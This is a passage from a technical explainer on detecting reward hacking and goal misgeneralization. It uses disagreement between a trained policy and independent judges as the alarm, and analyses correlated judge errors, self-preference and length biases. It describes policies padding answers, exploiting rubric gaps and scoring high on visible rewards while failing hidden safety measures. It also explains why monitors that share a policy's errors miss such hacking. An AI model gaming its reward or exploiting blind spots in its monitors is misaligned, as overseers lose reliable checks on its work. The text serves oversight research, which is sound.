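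Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because a stricter judge gives lower scores even to an honest policy. They look instead at whether one curve falls while the other rises, which a fixed bias can't cause. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could also produce this pattern, so they examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited and how the responses had changed. Both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

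A policy can also exploit a reward that it never trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small grid-based games that have a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Frontier models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden measure, without any training on the task. Training on the visible reward increased that reward further but did not improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. When the policy hasn't trained on the reward, the log-ratio may show nothing, because no training on that reward changed the policy. A judge with access to the hidden measure could still object to the policy's behavior.

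### Failures that appear in new conditions

The agreement between a policy and its training reward model holds only on prompts where training reached the optimum. Goal misgeneralization occurs on other prompts.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the policy earns little reward in a new environment but its behaviour still looks goal-directed. They count behaviour as goal-directed if it is more probable, on average, assuming the policy pursues some reward than assuming it optimizes nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

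The training reward can expose goal misgeneralization, because a misgeneralized policy does badly on it. If an agent trained to collect a coin runs past it, a judge that scores agents on collecting the coin will rate that choice poorly. In reward hacking, by contrast, the policy does well on its training reward.

This works only if the training reward still scores correctly in the new conditions. A game's own scoring code usually does, but a reward model fitted to people's comparisons may have learned the same misleading cue as the policy. If the coin was at the end of the level in every clip that people compared, "reach the end" explains their choices just as well as "get the coin".

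Sometimes the correct score is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. When it had a free choice, it went to the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralization only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines. A reward given only for yellow lines would be zero for both objects, so a judge using it would score them equally, and the policy's choice of the gem would not contradict the judge.

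Loss of competence also lowers the reward, for example when an agent gets stuck or dies. The total amount of disagreement may not distinguish this from a misgeneralized goal, but looking at which choices the policy and judge disagree on should. A policy that has lost all competence chooses almost at random, so it matches a good judge on about half of two-way choices. A policy with a misgeneralized goal still agrees with the judge about avoiding obstacles, but reliably disagrees wherever the learned and intended goals conflict.

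### Five problems and three judges

The table shows the disagreement to expect from a well-trained policy. In the first three rows, the policy has gone wrong and the judge is sound, apart from any flaws the policy exploited. In the last two rows, the policy is fine, so any alarm is a false alarm.

| Problem | Training reward model | Second reward model, same data | Judge with different information |
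|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Almost none, because the policy learned this model's errors | Usually low, because the same comparisons tend to teach the same errors | High, if the judge has information about what the hack damages |
| Goal misgeneralization | High, if the model still scores correctly in the new conditions | High on the same condition, but both models may have learned the same misleading cue | High, if the judge measures the intended goal |
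| Loss of competence | High, with no consistent direction, because the policy's choices are nearly random | High, for the same reason | High, and an answer checker can confirm the mistakes |
| Harmless change of inputs | Ideally none, but new wording or layout can shift the scores | Similar, though the scores may shift by a different amount | None, if a checker can still read the answer |
| Error by the judge | None if the policy learned the error; some if it appears only on new inputs | Low for errors shared with the training reward model, higher for its own | High, because training gave the policy no reason to copy the error |

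The middle column is weak against hacking because some errors come from the way people make comparisons, and more data does not remove them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, but an assistant could conclude that she likes the taste. People comparing short clips of behaviour also consider what is likely to happen next, but the usual fitting method assumes they judge only the clip itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for comparisons of single steps, this method learns a reward that includes people's expectations about the future, even with unlimited data, so a second model fitted in the same way would converge on the same wrong reward.

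Even a small error of this type can do great damage. In their main example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, where it loses one point, to reach a prize, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the cycle earns about one point per step. If the reward model gives the unpleasant state five points, the best policy under that model is to stay there forever, which actually loses a point at every step.

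Whether a failure shows up as disagreement depends more on what information the judge has than on which model it is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this with three frontier models that judged a policy both with and without the rubric used to train it. The policy was trained on medical questions, with a strong verifier checking its answers against the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, so it did little to penalize padding or false claims.

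*DARC* (2026) describes cases that fit the last two rows, where a reward model's scores changed substantially with formatting or length while human ratings of the content stayed close together. It also describes reverse cases, where the scores were stable but the raters disagreed about correctness. *Targeting Misalignment* (2025) studies responses that a reward model scores highly but that are very unlikely under the base policy. It recommends seeking human feedback or other outside evidence on these responses, since either model may be wrong.

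### A reward model that overrates long answers

Length is a useful example because it is easy to measure and appears in several rows of the table. According to Wang and colleagues, raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness, reward models learn the association, and policies then pad their answers.

Suppose a prompt has a plain answer worth 1.0 and a padded answer worth 0.9. The reward model adds 0.3 for the extra length, so it scores them 1.0 and 1.2. A perfectly trained policy's implicit reward favours the padded answer by the same 0.2, so the policy and the training reward model agree. A second model fitted to the same comparisons might add 0.25 for length. It would still favour the padded answer, by 0.15, so it would also agree with the policy. A judge that gives no credit for length would favour the plain answer by 0.1, and its disagreement with the policy would trigger the warning.

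A program that checks answers also ignores length, but it might not help here. If both responses reach the correct answer, the program gives them equal scores. It would score the padded response lower only if that response gave a wrong answer.

The same symptom could come from a different failure. Suppose the reward model is accurate, but every training question needed a detailed answer. The policy might learn to write at length even when users ask simple questions. This is goal misgeneralization, and the training reward model would reveal it by scoring the shorter answers higher. If the policy instead lost its competence on questions in an unfamiliar language, its disagreements with the judge would have no steady relation to length.

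The judge may have a length bias of its own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, in short and wordy versions that averaged 171 and 477 words. All five had a significant length bias. The oldest favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. With one of these newer models as the judge, a policy could trigger the warning by giving a correct answer in full.

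### How a weaker penalty magnifies the error

A reward model's error matters more when developers let the policy move further from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much more. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\delta$ the reward model's error, so that the policy trains on $r^* + \delta$. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

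$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{true}}(y\mid x)\; \frac{e^{\,\delta(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{true}}}\!\left[e^{\,\delta/\beta}\right]},$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. The fraction, call it $w$, is the factor by which the error changes each response's probability. In an equivalent form, their result for the true reward lost is

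$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{true}}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{proxy}}}[r^*] = -\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{true}}}(r^*, w).$$

The loss is positive when the reward model tends to overrate worse responses. If $w$ is uncorrelated with true quality, the average loss is zero. The penalty $\beta$ appears in an exponent, so halving it squares the effect of an error on the odds between two responses.

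The next table applies this to the padded answer, assuming the reference policy gives it 20% of the time and the plain answer otherwise.

| $\beta$ | Error's effect on the odds of padding | Padded answers with an accurate reward | Padded answers with the biased reward | Average quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ×4.5 | 13% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | ×20 | 8% | 65% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | ×403 | 3% | 93% | 0.09 |

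The effect on the odds grows exponentially, but the quality lost cannot exceed 0.1, the difference in quality between the two answers. The implicit reward favours the padded answer by 0.2 in every row, because multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta$ cancels the change in the penalty. An alarm that compared only this implicit reward difference with the judge's would therefore give the same reading at all three settings, although padding became more than twice as common. Sampling the policy's answers would show the change.

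The effect on length also seems to depend on the prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the original model's answers to a set of open-ended questions averaged 668 tokens. Training with a reward model on chat prompts raised this to 729, but training with the same kind of reward on mathematics prompts lowered it to 400. Training with an answer checker gave averages of 434 to 440. Longer answers don't prove hacking either, since length alone did not explain the improvement in scores in these experiments.

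A known bias is hard to remove exactly from a reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a model's estimates of correctness as a reward and found that they fell as answers got longer, even among correct answers. Training shortened responses by 35% with no correction for length and lengthened them by 34% with full correction. The paper describes such a bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". It isn't entirely harmless in an alarm, because a biased judge can reverse close comparisons, but the policy isn't learning to exploit it.

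Correcting one bias can also lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, but it expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. A judge built by removing the length bias from the training reward model would catch padding, but it would keep any tendency to reward overconfidence.

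Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward of those responses is known. They propose evaluating responses from the policy trained on the corrected reward, and tracking several features at once. The same precaution makes sense when choosing a judge, since one that seems unbiased on old responses may have flaws that appear only on the policy's new ones.

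### Disagreement left over from training

Policies are not perfectly trained, so they disagree somewhat with their training reward models even when nothing else is wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the most reward a policy could gain for a given KL divergence from the original model, then compared this limit with the results of training on summarization and safety tasks. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, all fell well short. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the limit, but required almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest KL divergences.

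The shortfall only sometimes causes disagreement about rankings. If training had gone only halfway in the example, the implicit reward would favour the padded answer by 0.1 instead of 0.2, but the order would be the same. Rankings reverse when training is uneven, for instance because raising the probability of one response also raises that of a similar but worse one. Chen and colleagues measured how far trained policies' rankings fall short of the ideal. They also found that ranking accuracy and the rate at which people or models preferred the policy's outputs rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference. A poor ranking on fixed pairs is therefore an unreliable sign of bad outputs.

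An evaluator can account for the disagreement that remains after training by measuring it on new prompts similar to the training prompts. If the policy and its training reward model disagree on 15% of pairs from those prompts, a 15% rate on another set of prompts is unremarkable, but a 40% rate needs an explanation. This baseline also includes errors in estimating the policy's preferences.

The baseline can also mislead, because some of the leftover disagreement may be cases where the policy has not yet learned the reward model's mistakes. At the start of training in the length example, the implicit reward of both answers is zero, so the policy's preference differs from the training reward model's by 0.2 and from the length-indifferent judge's by 0.1. By the end, the first gap has shrunk to zero and the second has grown to 0.3. If the reward model had been accurate, both gaps would have shrunk.

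## Choosing a judge that does not share the policy's errors

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that the policy and judge share, so the judge needs to be accurate and to make its mistakes on different items from the policy's. Suppose a policy and a judge each make the wrong two-way choice on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items, so disagreement reveals 90% of the policy's errors. If both are wrong on 6% of items, disagreement reveals only 40%.

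The alarm goes off on 18% of items in the first case and 8% in the second. In both cases, half of the alarms come from policy errors, so developers who investigated every alarm would see the same precision and couldn't tell that the second judge misses most errors. They couldn't tell from the lower alarm rate either, since a better policy would also set off fewer alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. If the two error rates are $a$ and $b$ and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the share of items on which both err is

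$$c = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess. The share of policy errors that disagreement exposes is $1 - c/a$. In the example, an overlap of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

### How often models make the same mistakes

That correlation is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of frontier models.

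The next table applies the formula to these averages, for a policy that errs on 8% of choices as the three frontier models did.

| Judge | Policy errors exposed | Choices that set off the alarm | Alarms that are the policy's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 35% | 13% |

The weak judge exposes more of the policy's errors because its own errors are nearly independent of the policy's. However, it sets off more than five times as many alarms, and about seven in eight of them result from its own mistakes. Which judge is more useful depends on how many alarms the developers can investigate.

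Shared errors are common among older models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates matter for an alarm when there are more than two options, because a policy and judge that are both wrong still disagree if they choose different answers.

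A model's developer is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. In the first dataset, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

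Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

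where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for independent models of the same accuracy. On questions with ten options, two models with 90% accuracy have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.811. If they match 90% of the time, the measure is 0.47. Across 130 models, it rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

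Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine models marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the partial correlation between similarity and marks, controlling for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

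Choosing a judge from another model family gives only limited protection against shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

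Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the models' families. The models assessed fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

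### Judges and familiar text

A policy's own model is an especially poor judge of it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) showed that leading models of the time could recognize their own outputs and favoured them. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that stronger recognition was associated with stronger bias, and that fine-tuning intensified both.

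The bias persists when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether outputs met yes/no criteria that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a unit test. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio probably looks so extreme because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failing code. Shared error may explain some of the gap, since a model that overlooks a bug when writing code may well overlook it again when checking. On simple formatting instructions the bias was much smaller, and only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant effect.

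Judges also favour responses from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four open-weight families, with no model judging its own responses. Each family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges. Relatives' wording was also more predictable to the judge, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, although they don't claim that predictability caused the preference.

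Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in a test that removed wording as a factor. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, they asked ten models to evaluate sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, even if the label was false. Evaluators should therefore hide authorship from the judge. The results also suggest having a third model rewrite both responses in one style, provided somebody checks that the rewrites keep the content.

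### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Reward models usually start as language models already trained on a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the starting model still influences the reward model's scores. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that, of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom".

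Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models' probabilities showed the same difference.

Christian and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset, which still did not close the gap between either model and a third built on Qwen. Another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities.

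A policy and a judge that start from the same pretrained model are likely to have similar leanings before either trains on any comparisons. A judge built on a different pretrained model avoids this but has its own leanings. It may disagree with the policy on a question about values only because one started from Llama and the other from Gemma. Developers could check by training a second reward model on the judge's data, starting from the policy's pretrained model. If the disagreement disappears, pretraining is the likely source, although this wouldn't show which preference is better.

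### Five candidate judges

| Judge | Cost | Information it uses | Main weakness on unfamiliar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | Almost none, as it already exists | Prompt and response | The policy has learned its errors |
| Reward model from another family | A download, or tens of thousands of comparisons to train one | Prompt and response | It may share errors in the comparisons and adds leanings from its own pretraining |
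| Prompted language model with written principles | One or more model calls per item | Prompt, response, principles and any documents supplied | Its accuracy can fall sharply on a new kind of question |
| Program that checks answers | Expert time to write, then very little | Only the properties it tests | It may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| People | The most money and time per item | Context, outside sources and experience | They disagree, and may lack the expertise to spot an error |

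Besides having the errors that the policy has learned, the training reward model may be less accurate on outputs unlike its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound on a reward model's error in use that depends on its error on the training data and on an amplification factor, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those data. A low error on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on responses that were rare in training. The same applies to a reward model from another family if it was trained on comparisons of similar responses.

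A prompted language model can use information that neither reward model has, such as a medical guideline or a rule that length earns no credit. Developers should write these principles independently of any rubric used in training, because copying the rubric would repeat its omissions. Such a judge can be very accurate, but its accuracy varies with the task. The frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were 92% accurate on RewardBench and 71% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% on formatting instructions and from 46% to 97% on unit tests.

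The order of the responses can also affect a judge's verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two responses, their judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. These were open-weight models several generations old, so current judges may do better, but asking in both orders takes only one extra call. An evaluator can then treat a reversal as no verdict.

A prompted judge does not always get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the training reward, and checked those estimates against an answer key for all 25,600 responses from a training run. The judge's calibration error, the typical gap between its probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers, was 0.07, about half that of another judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.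 The test used a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and questions with definite answers, which probably give a policy less room to exploit the judge than open-ended advice does.

A program that checks answers is unlikely to share mistakes that a policy learned from people's comparisons. Pombal and colleagues could check their twelve language-model judges against programs because the criteria were exact. Few useful properties of open-ended advice are that easy to specify. A checker also loses its independence if developers used it to compute the training reward. Keeping some tests out of training partly avoids this, but a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw common to all the tests will pass the held-out ones too.

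Human judges are expensive, and they disagree with one another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) spent $77.81 on model calls to score response quality, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Awuni and colleagues asked three graduate-level researchers to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of pairs.

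People's mistakes seem to vary more than models' mistakes do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research with different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and forecasting is only loosely related to judging responses. People can still share errors with a policy trained on human comparisons. A reviewer who skims two answers and picks the longer one repeats the habit that taught the policy to pad. Reviewers who have more time and the means to check facts should share fewer of the policy's errors than the original raters did.

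On this evidence, a checking program is the first choice where it covers what matters, ideally with tests that the policy never trained on. For open-ended work, the most practical judge is probably a capable language model from another family, with access to information that the training reward lacked. Having people judge everything is too expensive, but they can label a sample to check whether the other judge is independent enough.

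### Keeping a judge current

A fixed reward model goes out of date as training changes the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states. For each response, an added component combines the output of the policy's last layer with the reward model's summary of the text, and a scoring layer turns the result into a reward. After each round of policy training, R2M updates only these two parts of the reward model.

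These updates require no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the response with the highest reward score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The original reward model agreed with the labels on 72.3% of held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences supplied by an AI model. Adding the untrained component lowered agreement to 68 or 69%, depending on the policy, but training raised it to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. Policies trained with R2M also performed better at conversation and summarization.

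Higher accuracy would help an alarm, but R2M may make the judge less independent of the policy. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the reward model's errors overlapped with the policy's. If the policy's internal states represent padded answers and good ones similarly, a score that uses those states may also confuse the two. Labelling comparisons with the reward model's own scores could reinforce the error, because an overrated answer becomes an example of what to prefer. The accuracy test might not reveal this, because it used an existing set of comparisons instead of the policy's latest responses.

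A small loss of independence would cancel the benefit of a more accurate judge. Suppose the policy errs on 10% of choices, and its errors correlate at 0.20 with those of the original reward model, which errs on 28%. Disagreement exposes about 45% of the policy's errors. If R2M cuts the judge's error rate to 22%, a rise in the correlation to 0.26 would leave that share about the same. Developers could use R2M for training and a judge without access to the policy's internal states for the warning signal. If they want R2M as the judge, they should measure how much its errors overlap with the policy's before and after R2M's updates.

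### Measuring the overlap before use

Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate each pairing of model and judge. For the alarm, that could work as follows.

1. Draw prompts from the intended use and collect two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have people or a reliable program label the better response, using a source that plays no other part in the alarm.
3. Record which response the policy favours and which the judge favours, with authorship hidden and both orders tried.
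4. Count the items on which only the policy is wrong, only the judge is wrong, and both are wrong.
5. Divide the first count by all the policy's errors to find the share exposed, and by all the alarms to find the precision.

The sample must include items on which the policy and judge agree, because labelling only the alarms gives their precision but reveals none of the shared errors. If alarms are rare, evaluators can label a larger fraction of them than of the agreements, then weight the counts to match the original proportions. In the opening example with 6% overlap, 300 labelled agreements would contain about 20 shared errors.

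The fewer policy errors a labelled sample contains, the less precisely it can measure the share of errors that disagreement exposes. Hossain and colleagues suggest that about 100 trusted labels are enough to choose among ways of combining judges. But if the policy errs on 10% of items, 100 labels will include only about ten of its errors. If disagreement exposes four of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 12% to 74%. With 1,000 labels and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%.

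Mistakes in the labels make two good evaluators look as if they share errors. When a labeller picks the worse response, a policy and judge that both chose correctly will both appear wrong. In the opening example with independent errors, random mistakes in 5% of labels would reduce the share of policy errors that the judge appears to expose from 90% to 64%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this result for numerical scores. Its correction uses two reference sources with independent errors, preferably sources of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. For a small sample, a simpler precaution is to have a second expert label every item without seeing the first label, then resolve the differences.

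Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of prompt, since a judge that works well on coding questions may be much less useful on medical ones. They also need to repeat the measurement when the policy or judge changes. Between measurements, a method from Gorbett and colleagues can reveal some shared errors without labels. It presents two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If the policy and judge both accept both statements, they share an error. On three datasets, 8 to 37% of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false, and the method could show without labels that at least 2 to 11% were false. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

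## Turning two rankings into a disagreement score

A policy's implicit rewards and a judge's scores for the same responses are two lists of numbers, usually on unrelated scales. To use them as a warning signal, we have to reduce them to one number, the disagreement score. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute this score, and two of them can flag different responses from the same data.

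### Four scores and what each one suits

The simplest score is the share of response pairs that the policy and the judge rank in opposite order. An evaluator takes two responses to a prompt, notes which one the policy ranks higher and which one the judge does, and repeats this over many prompts. Only the order matters, so the policy and the judge don't need to score responses on the same scale, but a disagreement over a near tie counts as much as one over a pair that both rank far apart.

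The difference in reward margins keeps the sizes. A margin is one response's score minus another's. With $r_J$ for the judge's score and $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the difference for responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$M_1 = \bigl|\,(r_J(y_1)-r_J(y_2)) - (\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\,\bigr|.$$

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the formula for the implicit reward. If the judge is the training reward model and training was perfect, $M_1$ is zero for every pair. With any other judge, $M_1$ means little unless one point from the judge equals about one point of implicit reward. For a judge that scores out of ten, an evaluator would first have to fit a conversion factor on ordinary prompts.

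Kendall's tau compares two rankings of several responses to one prompt. Among $N$ responses there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If the policy and judge agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Without ties, Kendall's tau equals 1 minus twice the share of response pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when the rankings agree on half the pairs, and −1 for reversed rankings. Tau is very noisy for short lists. Two random rankings of four responses have a tau of 0.33 or more 38% of the time. The standard deviation of tau for random rankings is 0.49 with four responses and 0.29 with eight.

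The last score picks out individual responses. It is the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS), which Zixuan Liu and three colleagues introduced in *Targeting Misalignment*. For each prompt, an evaluator samples several responses and expresses both sides' scores as standard deviations above or below that prompt's average. PACS is the gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r_J(x,y)-\mu_J}{\sigma_J} - \frac{s(x,y)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right|.$$

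Liu and colleagues use the policy's log-probability for $s$, but the implicit reward fits the formula equally well. Standardizing removes the problem of scale but magnifies small differences. Judge scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 become the same numbers as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so noise in the scores of four equally good answers can produce large gaps. Ignoring prompts on which the judge's scores barely vary would help. With only two responses, every standardized score is 1 or −1, so PACS is either 0 or 2 and shows only whether the policy and the judge favour the same response.

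| Score | Best suited to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opposite pairs | A batch of prompts with two responses each | Only the order |
| Difference in margins | One pair of responses | Scores on a common scale |
| Kendall's tau | A prompt with about eight or more responses | Only the order |
| PACS | One response among several to the same prompt | Scores that vary enough to standardize |

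Developers can also average tau or PACS over a batch, which reduces the noise but hides a failure confined to a few prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Response | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Implicit reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −30 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | −42 | −38 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | −25 | −27 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
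| D | −50 | −62 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The policy's implicit reward ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and the judge ranks them B, C, A, D. The two rankings disagree on two of the six pairs (A with B, and A with C), so the share of pairs ranked in opposite order is 33% and tau is 0.33. Four responses are too few for either number to justify an alarm.

The margins give more detail. The judge puts B 1.5 points above A, whereas the policy puts it 0.6 below, and this difference of 2.1 is the largest of the six pairs. The second largest, 1.9, comes from B and D, even though both rank B higher, the judge by 3.5 points and the policy by 1.6. A and C, which the judge and the policy rank in opposite orders, come third with 1.7. An alarm based on margins should therefore check the order of each pair as well as the size of the difference.

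PACS depends on what stands in for the policy's preferences. The table gives three versions, all with the same judge.

| Response | PACS from implicit reward | PACS from policy log-probability | PACS from reference log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The implicit reward flags A. Training made A about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, although the judge rated it average for this prompt. An investigator would want to know why the training reward favored it.

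Using the policy's raw log-probability flags B, the answer the judge ranks highest, because B's log-probability of −38 is only close to the average of the four. But B was already unlikely under the reference policy, and training made it 55 times as likely, so the apparent disagreement comes from the reference policy and training was reducing it.

The raw score is still useful. C remains the policy's most probable response, about 20 times as likely as A, even though training lowered its probability. Raw probabilities matter more for predicting what users will see.

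A's score is the lowest of the four in the last column. An evaluator who ran PACS on the model before reward training would have had no reason to look at A, the response that training was about to promote most.

All of these scores also depend on which other responses are in the set. The policy and the judge both rank D last, and the policy would almost never write it. Without D, tau falls from 0.33 to −0.33, and A's score from the implicit reward rises from 1.23 to 2.29. Adding obviously bad answers makes a policy and judge seem to agree more, which is another reason to score responses sampled from the policy.

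### What length does to the raw score

Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a training method that uses no reference policy, corrects for this by dividing the total by the number of tokens.

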